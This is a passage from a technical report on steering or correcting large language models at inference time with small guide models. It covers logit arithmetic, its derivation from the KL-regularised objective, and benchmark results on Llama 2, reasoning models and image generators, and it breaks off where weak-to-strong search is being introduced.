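# Small models that steer or correct large language models at inference time

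## Background: how a language model can be changed without retraining it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A developer who wants different behaviour normally trains the model further, which changes the weights. Inference means running a trained model, and inference-time steering acts on the output during that run without changing the weights. Often a second language model, many times smaller than the first, does the steering.

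In this report, the target is the large model being steered or corrected. Its weights stay fixed. A guide is a small model, or a pair of small models, that influences the target while the target is writing. A corrector is a small model that reads the target's finished answer and writes a revised version.

### How a model writes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

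$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the last logit multiplies its exponential by about 7.4 and raises that token's probability from 9% to 42%. Much of inference-time steering consists of additions like this one, with a small model supplying the number to add.

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A model's probability for a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the answer's tokens.

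The rule for picking tokens affects what a model writes, and it can be changed without retraining. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Li and colleagues note that searching for the most probable text tends to produce short, repetitive writing, while sampling can drift off topic.

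### What training adds, and what it costs

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the weights on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, so that the model predicts each next token better. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two replies to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta with 405 billion weights, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

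The first of those later stages, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, curated set of questions with good answers.

Preference tuning works on whole answers. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model: a language model refitted to output a single number, a score for how good a text is. The standard fitting rule converts a gap between two scores into a chance of winning the comparison, so that an answer scoring one point higher should win 73% of the time and one scoring three points higher 95%. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the main model $\pi$ to solve

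$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a penalty holds the new model near the old one.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For example, if the old model answers "yes" or "no" with equal chance and the new one answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The penalty on this divergence matters because the reward model only approximates what people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by adjusting the weights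 directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

All this takes a lot of computing power and memory for a very large model. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 7 billion weights (a "7B" model) but falls far short of what is needed to train it, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. RLHF also usually keeps four models loaded: the one being trained, a critic that estimates future reward, the reward model, and the frozen reference copy. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate from model sizes alone that tuning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources needed to train a separate 7B corrector, and that tuning it with RLHF takes 22.5 times. Lambert reports that the reinforcement-learning stage for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a mid-sized reasoning model released in November 2025, took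 four weeks on 200 GPUs.

The owner of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, keeps the weights private. Even outsiders who could afford to retrain the model can adjust its weights only through whatever tuning service the owner chooses to sell.

### Four kinds of intervention

A guide can shift the target's predictions. At every token, a program takes the logits of a small model after tuning, subtracts the logits of the same model before tuning, and adds the difference to the target's logits. A guide can also score continuations. The target writes several candidates, and only those with the best scores are kept. A corrector rewrites the answer after the target has finished. Weight extrapolation uses no small model. It takes two saved versions (checkpoints) of one model, from before and after a stage of alignment training, and moves the weights further in the direction that training moved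 them.

These schemes require very different levels of access to the target model. Weight extrapolation needs the full weights of both checkpoints, so Zheng and colleagues could not apply it to Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen, whose developers had published the final versions but not the earlier checkpoints.

Shifting a model's predictions doesn't require access to its weights, but it does require its logits at every step, and the small models must share its vocabulary. Commercial services limit access to logits. When Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-3.5 in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, they could see only its five most probable tokens at each step.

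Scoring continuations doesn't require the target's logits. The target only has to be able to continue a half-written answer. If the two models' vocabularies differ, the program converts the target's tokens to plain text and re-encodes them for the guide, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues do in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024). In a variant described in *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small, well-aligned model writes the opening of the answer and the large model continues it. A corrector needs the least access, only the prompt and the target's finished text, so Ji and colleagues could use one trained corrector on the outputs of eleven different models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

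### Early history

The prediction-shifting scheme in its present form goes back to Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who wanted to stop the language model GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They tuned one small copy on inoffensive internet comments (the "expert") and another on toxic ones (the "anti-expert"), and computed

$$\text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

where $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the target, expert and anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is a strength setting, 2 in their detoxification tests. For 52% of harmless prompts, plain GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to an automatic classifier. Steering cut that to about 13% with guides as large as the target and to about 12% with the smallest guides. Shrinking the guides did cost some fluency. Perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable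 under a larger language model, was about 25 without steering, 32 with the large guides and 38 with the smallest. Some 650 toxic comments and three minutes of tuning were enough to match the strongest competing method. The trick also worked on GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which revealed only the top 100 tokens.

A year later, Li and colleagues used the small model as a bad example. Their method, contrastive decoding, needs no tuning. It subtracts the log-probabilities of a tiny model (125 million weights) from those of a large one (13 billion) to favour tokens that are much more probable under the large model, because faults such as repetition are worse in small models. Subtraction alone can also favour nonsensical tokens. In one of their examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion under the large model, but it scored higher than the correct continuation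 because its probability under the small model was even lower. They therefore discarded every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. With this filter, human raters judging coherence preferred the method's text 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling.

In October 2023, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues) used the same kind of addition to transfer a small model's fine-tuning to a large pretrained one. Liu, Han and colleagues followed with proxy-tuning in January 2024. Methods based on search, correction and weight extrapolation also appeared in 2024. By 2026 some researchers were studying how few tokens a guide could steer. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes steering at only 20% to 80% of tokens.

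Training-time weak-to-strong generalization is a related line of research that began in December 2023, and its terms are now used more widely. Researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one, and the strong model outperforms its labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. This method changes the strong model's weights, whereas steering leaves them fixed.

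### Two meanings of "weak"

"Weak-to-strong" now appears in the titles of methods that have little in common. Zhou and colleagues use "weak" to mean smaller and less capable. In comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, a judge model prefers the answers of their 7B guide models about one time in ten, and those of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the models being guided, about one time in three.

Zheng and colleagues call a model weak if it has the same size and pretraining as the strong one but is less well aligned with human preferences. Both of their starting checkpoints are weak in this sense, compared with the better-aligned model that extrapolation should reach. If a 7B guide improves a 70B target, that is evidence on whether a less capable system can improve a more capable one. If extrapolation improves a 70B model, it shows that the model's own alignment training stopped short, but it is not evidence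 about differences in ability.

### How researchers score the results

Open-ended requests, unlike arithmetic problems, do not have right answers that a program can check. Most of this literature therefore evaluates responses to them with a judge model, a strong language model that reads two answers and chooses between them. The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge chooses its answer, so a model identical to the reference would score 50%.

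Language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. The paper corrects for length with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the reference's. With this correction, the win rates in the same experiment were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in the comparison the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical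 significance (p = 0.07).

The correction removes only the effect of length. Bulleted lists and the order of the answers also affect judges' preferences. AlpacaEval randomises the order, but a guide that mainly teaches a target to format its replies nicely could still get a higher score. Lambert warns that preference tuning has often produced large gains on AlpacaEval without proportional gains on evaluations that are harder to game.

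Steering papers also report the gap closed, which is the steered target's gain over the unsteered target divided by the gain from tuning the target directly. If the untuned target scores 10, the steered one 40 and the tuned one 50, steering has closed 75% of the gap. This percentage doesn't show how well the small tuned model does alone. If the small model scores 45, it beats the steered target, and there is no reason to run the large model.

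Win rate and gap closed don't show whether a guide's scores still track quality once a search optimises hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the true quality of an answer. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling (write n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest). The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

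Researchers still use this design, now at larger scale. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70B reward model as the gold model and trains proxies of 0.6B to 4B on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gold score costs almost nothing to measure, so researchers can track it across thousands of answers, where human raters would be too expensive. But the gold model is also a language model trained on preferences, so the test can't reveal errors it shares with the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers.

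## The case for adding a small model's tuning to a large model's predictions

Logit arithmetic is the usual name for shifting a large model's predictions by the change that tuning made in a small model's logits. It is not obvious why a change measured in a 7B model should suit a 70B one. The argument that it could starts from the objective of preference tuning.

### From a penalty to an implicit reward

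Preference tuning searches for the model $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the untuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any prompt $x$ this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is the old model with the probability of each answer $y$ multiplied by a weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, that grows with the answer's reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. With $\pi^*$ defined this way, the objective becomes

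$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the old model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 2.7 and 1, and the new model answers "yes" 73% of the time. With a looser penalty, $\beta=0.5$, the weights are 7.4 and 1, and it answers "yes" 88% of the time.

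The formula also runs backwards. Take any tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and define a reward from it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

When this reward is substituted into the solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ cancel, leaving $\pi_{\text{ft}}$. Every tuned model is therefore its untuned version reweighted by some reward, and anyone who can run both versions can compute that reward. Mitchell and colleagues call the log ratio the implicit reward. The identity holds even for models tuned by supervised learning, without a reward. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) states it as a one-to-one correspondence between tuned models and rewards, once a convention fixes the reward's arbitrary constant.

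An identity this general says nothing yet about whether steering works. It would assign a reward just as readily to a model that someone had tuned to write gibberish. The substantive step is to keep the implicit reward from the small pair and swap the untuned model that it reweights for a larger one:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}$$

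Adding a small model's tuning to a large model's predictions is called emulated fine-tuning. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two candidate cities. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which place is correct. The large untuned model has learned the correct city but doesn't reliably answer the question asked. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small untuned model's cancels most of what they share, including their uncertainty about the city, and leaves a preference for places over years. Applying that preference to the large model makes the correct city the most probable answer.

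Adding a small model's tuning to a large model's predictions assumes that tuning would have taught both models the same preferences. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that if two untuned models differ by a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, and no single answer's reward weight is too far above the average, then applying the same reward to both gives steered models whose divergence is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This covers replacing a model with a similar one, but people steer a 70B model because it is unlike a 7B model. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the method is most useful, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

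### One token, worked through

A program applies the formula one token at a time. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant, which softmax ignores, so dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting logits. Liu and colleagues write proxy-tuning as

$$p=\text{softmax}\left(s_{M}+s_{M^+}-s_{M^-}\right)$$

where $s_M$, $s_{M^+}$ and $s_{M^-}$ are the logits of the target, the tuned guide and the untuned guide. With a vocabulary of three tokens, one step might look like this:

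| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Tuned guide | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| Untuned guide | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| Tuned minus untuned | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | |
| Target plus difference | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25, 0.69, 0.06 |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for A by 0.5 and raised its logit for B by 1.5. The large model originally gave A a higher logit than B, but adding the same changes to its logits reverses that order.

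Liu and colleagues point out that the sum can be regrouped as the tuned guide plus the difference between the two untuned models, $s_{M^+}+(s_M-s_{M^-})$. In the table that difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which adds the same amount to A and B. The guide alone therefore determines the choice between them, and running the large model only cuts C's probability from 0.09 to 0.06. Steering can do better than the guide alone only at tokens where the two untuned models' predictions differ.

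As in DExperts, a strength setting $\alpha$ can multiply the shift. At $\alpha=0.5$ the example's logits become (1.75, 1.75, 0), a tie between A and B. Multiplying the shift by $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the objective's penalty $\beta$ by $\alpha$, so stronger steering lets the predictions move further from the target's own. Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose throughout, while the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering also produces more refusals.

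### What the per-token rule leaves out

The exact solution normalises once over all possible answers, which requires a sum far too large to compute. The practical rule normalises over the vocabulary at every token, and can give different answers. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses the terms *global* product of experts for the exact solution and *local* product of experts for the practical rule.

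*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact correction for a single token: the logarithm of the average reward weight over all the answers the unsteered model would write after choosing that token. When the reward comes from a pair of small models, each answer's weight is a product of probability ratios, one per token. Logit arithmetic uses the ratio at the current token and drops the average over everything that follows.

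Suppose the target gives two possible first tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned and untuned guides agree at this token. Logit arithmetic then leaves the split at 0.5 and 0.5. But suppose the answers the target would write after A have an average reward weight of 1.5, and those after B an average of 0.5. The exact split is then in the ratio $0.5\times1.5$ to $0.5\times0.5$, which gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B.

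Averages like these arise even in a simple example. Suppose the target picks token A or B with equal probability, and the answer then ends well or badly. After either token, the untuned guide writes the good ending half the time and the tuned guide always does, so a good ending has a weight of 2 and a bad one a weight of 0. If the target alone would end well 75% of the time after A and 25% of the time after B, the average weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Logit arithmetic still picks A and B equally often, and then always produces the good ending. The exact solution picks A 75% of the time, because the target is more likely to reach a good ending from there. Logit arithmetic therefore produces B followed by a good ending twice as often as the exact solution would, although the target gives that combination a low probability.

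The error disappears if the target is the same size as the pair, in the sense that it is the pair's own untuned model. That model ends well half the time after A and half the time after B, so both averages are 1. The same holds for answers of any length, because the average weight of the continuations is

$$\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)=1$$

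If the large and small untuned models are identical, the dropped factor is 1 for every token, and the per-token rule gives exactly the tuned small model's predictions. Any error therefore comes from differences between the two untuned models, which are also what make the large model worth steering.

One experiment on a related method suggests that the error from normalising token by token may be mild. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a decoder in which a model writes several chains of reasoning for one question. At each token of the answer, the decoder multiplies the probabilities that the model gives after each chain, then normalises the result. The researchers compared this with a version that uses more compute to correct for the local normalisation, by keeping several partial answers and reweighting them as they grow. The two versions produced code that differed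 only in comments, variable names and equivalent rewrites of expressions. However, all the probabilities in the product come from a single model, so they probably differ less than those of a 7B pair and a 70B target.

Long answers are another reason for caution. Cohen and colleagues study a much cruder correction than logit arithmetic, adding the same fixed vector to the logits at every token of every answer. Their upper bound on the reward lost grows with the square root of the answer's length. A correction that depends on the context should make smaller errors, but these can also build up over thousands of tokens.

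### Results on Llama 2

The standard evidence for logit arithmetic is now history. In January 2024 Liu and colleagues took Llama 2, which Meta had released in untuned and chat versions at 7B, 13B and 70B. They used the two 7B models as the pair and steered the untuned 70B model. Because Meta had also tuned a 70B chat model, they could compare steering with the real thing. On average, steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the chat version at 70B, and 91% at 13B. The scores at 70B vary a great deal by benchmark:

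| Benchmark | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended requests (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, grade-school maths (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
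| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

(The rounded scores average 87%.)

The high average comes in large part from tests that the 7B chat model already passes alone. That model produced no toxic continuations, and it beat the 70B chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA. The untuned baseline is also very weak, because an untuned model often fails to answer at all without worked examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues left them out because the chat models handled them badly. Part of the "gap closed" therefore comes from getting the large model to respond to the question.

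A stricter measure is how much of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models steering closes. On AlpacaFarm it closes 5.5 of 7.9 points, about 70%. On GSM and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the two tests where the tuned large model has a clear lead, it closes 9 of 28.8 points and 3.3 of 12.4 points, between a quarter and a third. The steered 70B model matched or beat the 7B chat model on every test, so steering did combine the strengths of both models, but it fell well short of direct tuning on GSM and TruthfulQA.

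The TruthfulQA result is above 100% because the steered model's answers were true more often. Two classifiers marked 92.3% of its answers as true, against 85.8% for the 70B chat model, while the share of informative answers was one point lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of what it learned in pretraining, and that steering avoids this. That's a reasonable guess, but the steered model scored nine points lower than the chat model on the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, which is evidence against it.

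Steering did better on maths with a guide tuned for maths. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 7,500 GSM problems with worked solutions. Alone, it solved 40.6% of the test problems. The 70B model it steered solved 53.9%, slightly more than the 70B chat model, while a 70B model trained directly on the same problems solved 67.9%. More than 99.7% of the steered answers also put the final result after four hash signs, as the training data does. The untuned 70B model is very unlikely to write these signs, so a small pair can make even very improbable tokens the most likely.

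Steering worked less well on code. The guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained further on a large amount of code. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed its tests. On CodexEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, the guide alone scored 68.9% and the 70B model it steered scored 70.7%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the guide scored 53.6% and the steered model 50.6%. A steered 13B model scored below the guide on both, by 3 and 11 points. In these cases a user would do about as well or better with the 7B model alone. The directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2% on CodexEval and 67.6% on DS-1000.

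Liu and colleagues explain this by grouping the sum the second way, as the code guide plus the difference between a large and a small general-purpose model. That difference apparently adds little to a specialized model. The derivation gives another reason to expect trouble. Reading a tuned model as a reward is most natural when tuning selects among outputs the untuned model could already write. Training on a large amount of new code also teaches new content, and no theorem guarantees that content learned by a small model transfers as an adjustment to a large one.

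In the test with GPT-3.5, the guide was much weaker than the model it steered. It was a 7B model trained on news articles retrieved for 3,531 multiple-choice questions about recent events. This training raised its accuracy on the questions from 28.4% to 37.2%. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% alone and 56.5% when steered, a small but statistically significant gain. Each answer is a single letter, so the per-token approximation doesn't affect this result. The training articles were chosen to match the test questions, though, so a guide trained on ordinary news would probably have helped less.

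### Transferring long reasoning

The Llama 2 tests called for fairly short answers, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a pair of small models could bring out this behaviour in a large model. *RAST* (2025) does much the same with small models tuned by reinforcement learning.

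Zhang and colleagues' method, ThinkLogit, uses the proxy-tuning formula unchanged, with a strength of 1. The target is Qwen2.5-32B, which does not write long reasoning. The tuned guide is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model about 21 times smaller that the company DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. At a step where the target would continue with "Now" or "We", the shift may put "Wait" on top, and the text turns back to check itself. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and averaged the scores:

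| Benchmark (% correct) | 1.5B guide | 32B target | Steered | Steered, guide retrained with DPO | Fully tuned 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023, easier competition maths | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
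| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

Steering raised the target's average from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%, and the steered model beat both the guide and the target on all six benchmarks. On AIME 2025 its margin over the guide was negligible, at 19.2% to 18.8%, a difference of one correct answer in 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each). On the other five benchmarks, it beat the stronger of the two models by 5 to 8 percentage points.

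The fully tuned model in the last column is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples. Steering recovered 30% of the gap to it, and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which was tuned on only 1,000 examples. Both figures are far below the 88% for Llama 2, but this comparison is fairer because the untuned target model could already answer the questions.

Longer answers do not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the end of the target model's answer with "Wait" to make it continue, and putting one long worked example in the prompt. Both methods made answers longer, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes lower than the target model's accuracy on its own.

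In one case, a weaker guide improved a target that developers had already trained to reason. The pair was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before and after further reinforcement learning, and the target was the fully tuned 32B model from the table. On AIME 2025, the guide scored 23.8%, the target 35.0%, and the steered target 37.9%. On AIME 2024, steering added 1.7 points. Larger guides help more. With a 7B guide in place of the 1.5B one, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 14.6% to 35.8% on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues do not report the 7B guide's score alone, so it is unclear how much the 32B model added.

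The DPO variant is meant to fit the guide to its target. The researchers sampled answers from both models to problems in the MATH training set and built two kinds of preference pair. In one, a correct answer from the target beats a wrong one from the guide, which discourages the guide from spoiling answers the target gets right. In the other, a correct answer from the guide beats a wrong one from the target. Retraining the guide on 10,000 pairs raised the average by about one more point, to 43.5%, with the clearest gains in maths and a loss of 1.7 points on programming, which the training data did not cover. Both kinds of pair were necessary. On AMC 2023, guides trained on only one kind scored 57.2% and 51.9%, below the original guide's 62.2%.

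In one failure, the steered model was given a game in which players remove 1 or 4 counters from a stack. It correctly worked out that a stack of 21 is a win for the player to move, then listed 21 among the losing positions a few lines later. This error hid a pattern that repeats every five counters, and the model went back to working through stacks one at a time until it ran out of tokens. On a geometry problem, it rederived the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. One might expect such loops from a rule that steers with equal strength at every token and doesn't account for where the answer is heading. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they suggest lowering the strength when the text begins to repeat.

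### Models with different vocabularies

Logit arithmetic needs a shared vocabulary, which models from different developers rarely have. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. With this matching, the 1.5B Qwen guide raised the scores of target models from Meta, Ai2 and LG on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by up to 25.9 percentage points. The matches are approximate, since one model may have a single token for a word that another splits in two.

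Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove the mismatch by converting every model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, the basic unit in which computers store text. Any two models then share a vocabulary of 256 possible bytes. The conversion needs care because a model's predictions can be distorted when the text stops partway through a token. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because its training data always had "world" as a single token, never "wor" followed by "ld". Given only "Hello", the same model gives the token for "world" a probability of about 0.03.

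ByteSampler tracks every valid way of dividing the text into tokens, including divisions whose last token runs past the end of the text so far. It then adds up the probabilities of the divisions that imply the same next byte. The number of divisions stays small however long the text is, because the division of all but the last few bytes is already settled.

The researchers used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model from Meta, with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the untuned target scored 55.3%, the tuned guide 51.9% and the steered target 76.6%. The prompts included five worked examples, so the target did not start near zero as Llama 2 had. The gain of more than 20 points over both models is the strongest evidence in these experiments that steering can combine a small model's tuning with a large model's ability. On MMLU, a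 multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the steered target scored 59.5%, the guide 35.2% and the untuned target 27.8%. The untuned target had no worked examples in this test and scored barely above chance.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the steered 8B model and the 1B guide alone had the same length-controlled win rate, 33.5%. Compared with the guide alone, steering brought large gains on questions with right answers but none on open-ended requests. With Llama 2, the steered 70B model had beaten its guide on open-ended requests too, by 5.5 points.

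### Image and video generators

In September 2026 Xie, Zhang and Gong, in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, carried the idea over to flow models, which generate images and videos. A flow model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which tells the program how to change every number in the noisy image. Their method, AlignGraft, runs a small model from before and after reinforcement learning alongside the large one and adds the difference in velocities:

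$$v^*=v_{\text{large}}+w\left(v_{\text{small}}^{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{small}}^{\text{untuned}}\right)$$

The strength $w$ corresponds to $\alpha$, and the formula comes from the same reweighting of probabilities. Multiplying one distribution by the ratio of two others adds the difference of their *scores* to its own, where a score is the direction in which an image's log-probability rises fastest. For a noisy image $z$ at noise level $t$, the score is $-\left(z+(1-t)\,v\right)/t$. All three models receive the same $z$ and $t$, so $z$ and $t$ cancel and only the velocities $v$ remain.

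Xie and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for a single step when the sampler adds some fresh noise. Over a whole image it is only approximate, much as it is for text, because the small pair's signal at a half-finished stage reflects how good the result would be if the small model finished the image, but the large model will finish it. As with text, the error disappears when the large model is the pair's untuned model.

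In the main test, a pair based on the 2.5B Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium steered the 8B Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, the large model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The score for positions improved most, from 0.28 to 0.91. The tuned small model scored higher still by itself, at 0.93, as also happened with Llama 2 on code. On HPS v2.1, a model that predicts which images people prefer, the steered large model scored 0.336 and the tuned small model 0.332. A 1.3B video pair raised a 14B video model's score on the same measure from 0.229 to 0.284, just above the tuned small model's 0.278.

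The pair and the target must use the same internal representation of images, much as language models need a shared vocabulary. Xie and colleagues leave targets with a different representation to future work. They varied the strength on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.5 to as much as 8. Five of the six measures rose and then declined, while the sixth, which checks whether text in the image is legible, levelled off.

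## The case for letting small models score a large model's search

Logit arithmetic changes the target's prediction at every token, whereas weak-to-strong search, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in May 2024, leaves those predictions unchanged. The target generates several candidate continuations at a time. A pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, scores them, and a program keeps the best. The small models only have to rank the candidates better than chance, not write good answers themselves.

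### A score for half-written text

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so it wastes most of the computation on any answer that goes wrong in its first sentence. An ordinary reward model can't help by scoring partial answers, because it was trained on people's comparisons of finished ones.

The implicit reward can, because the log ratio between the tuned and untuned guides splits into a sum over tokens:

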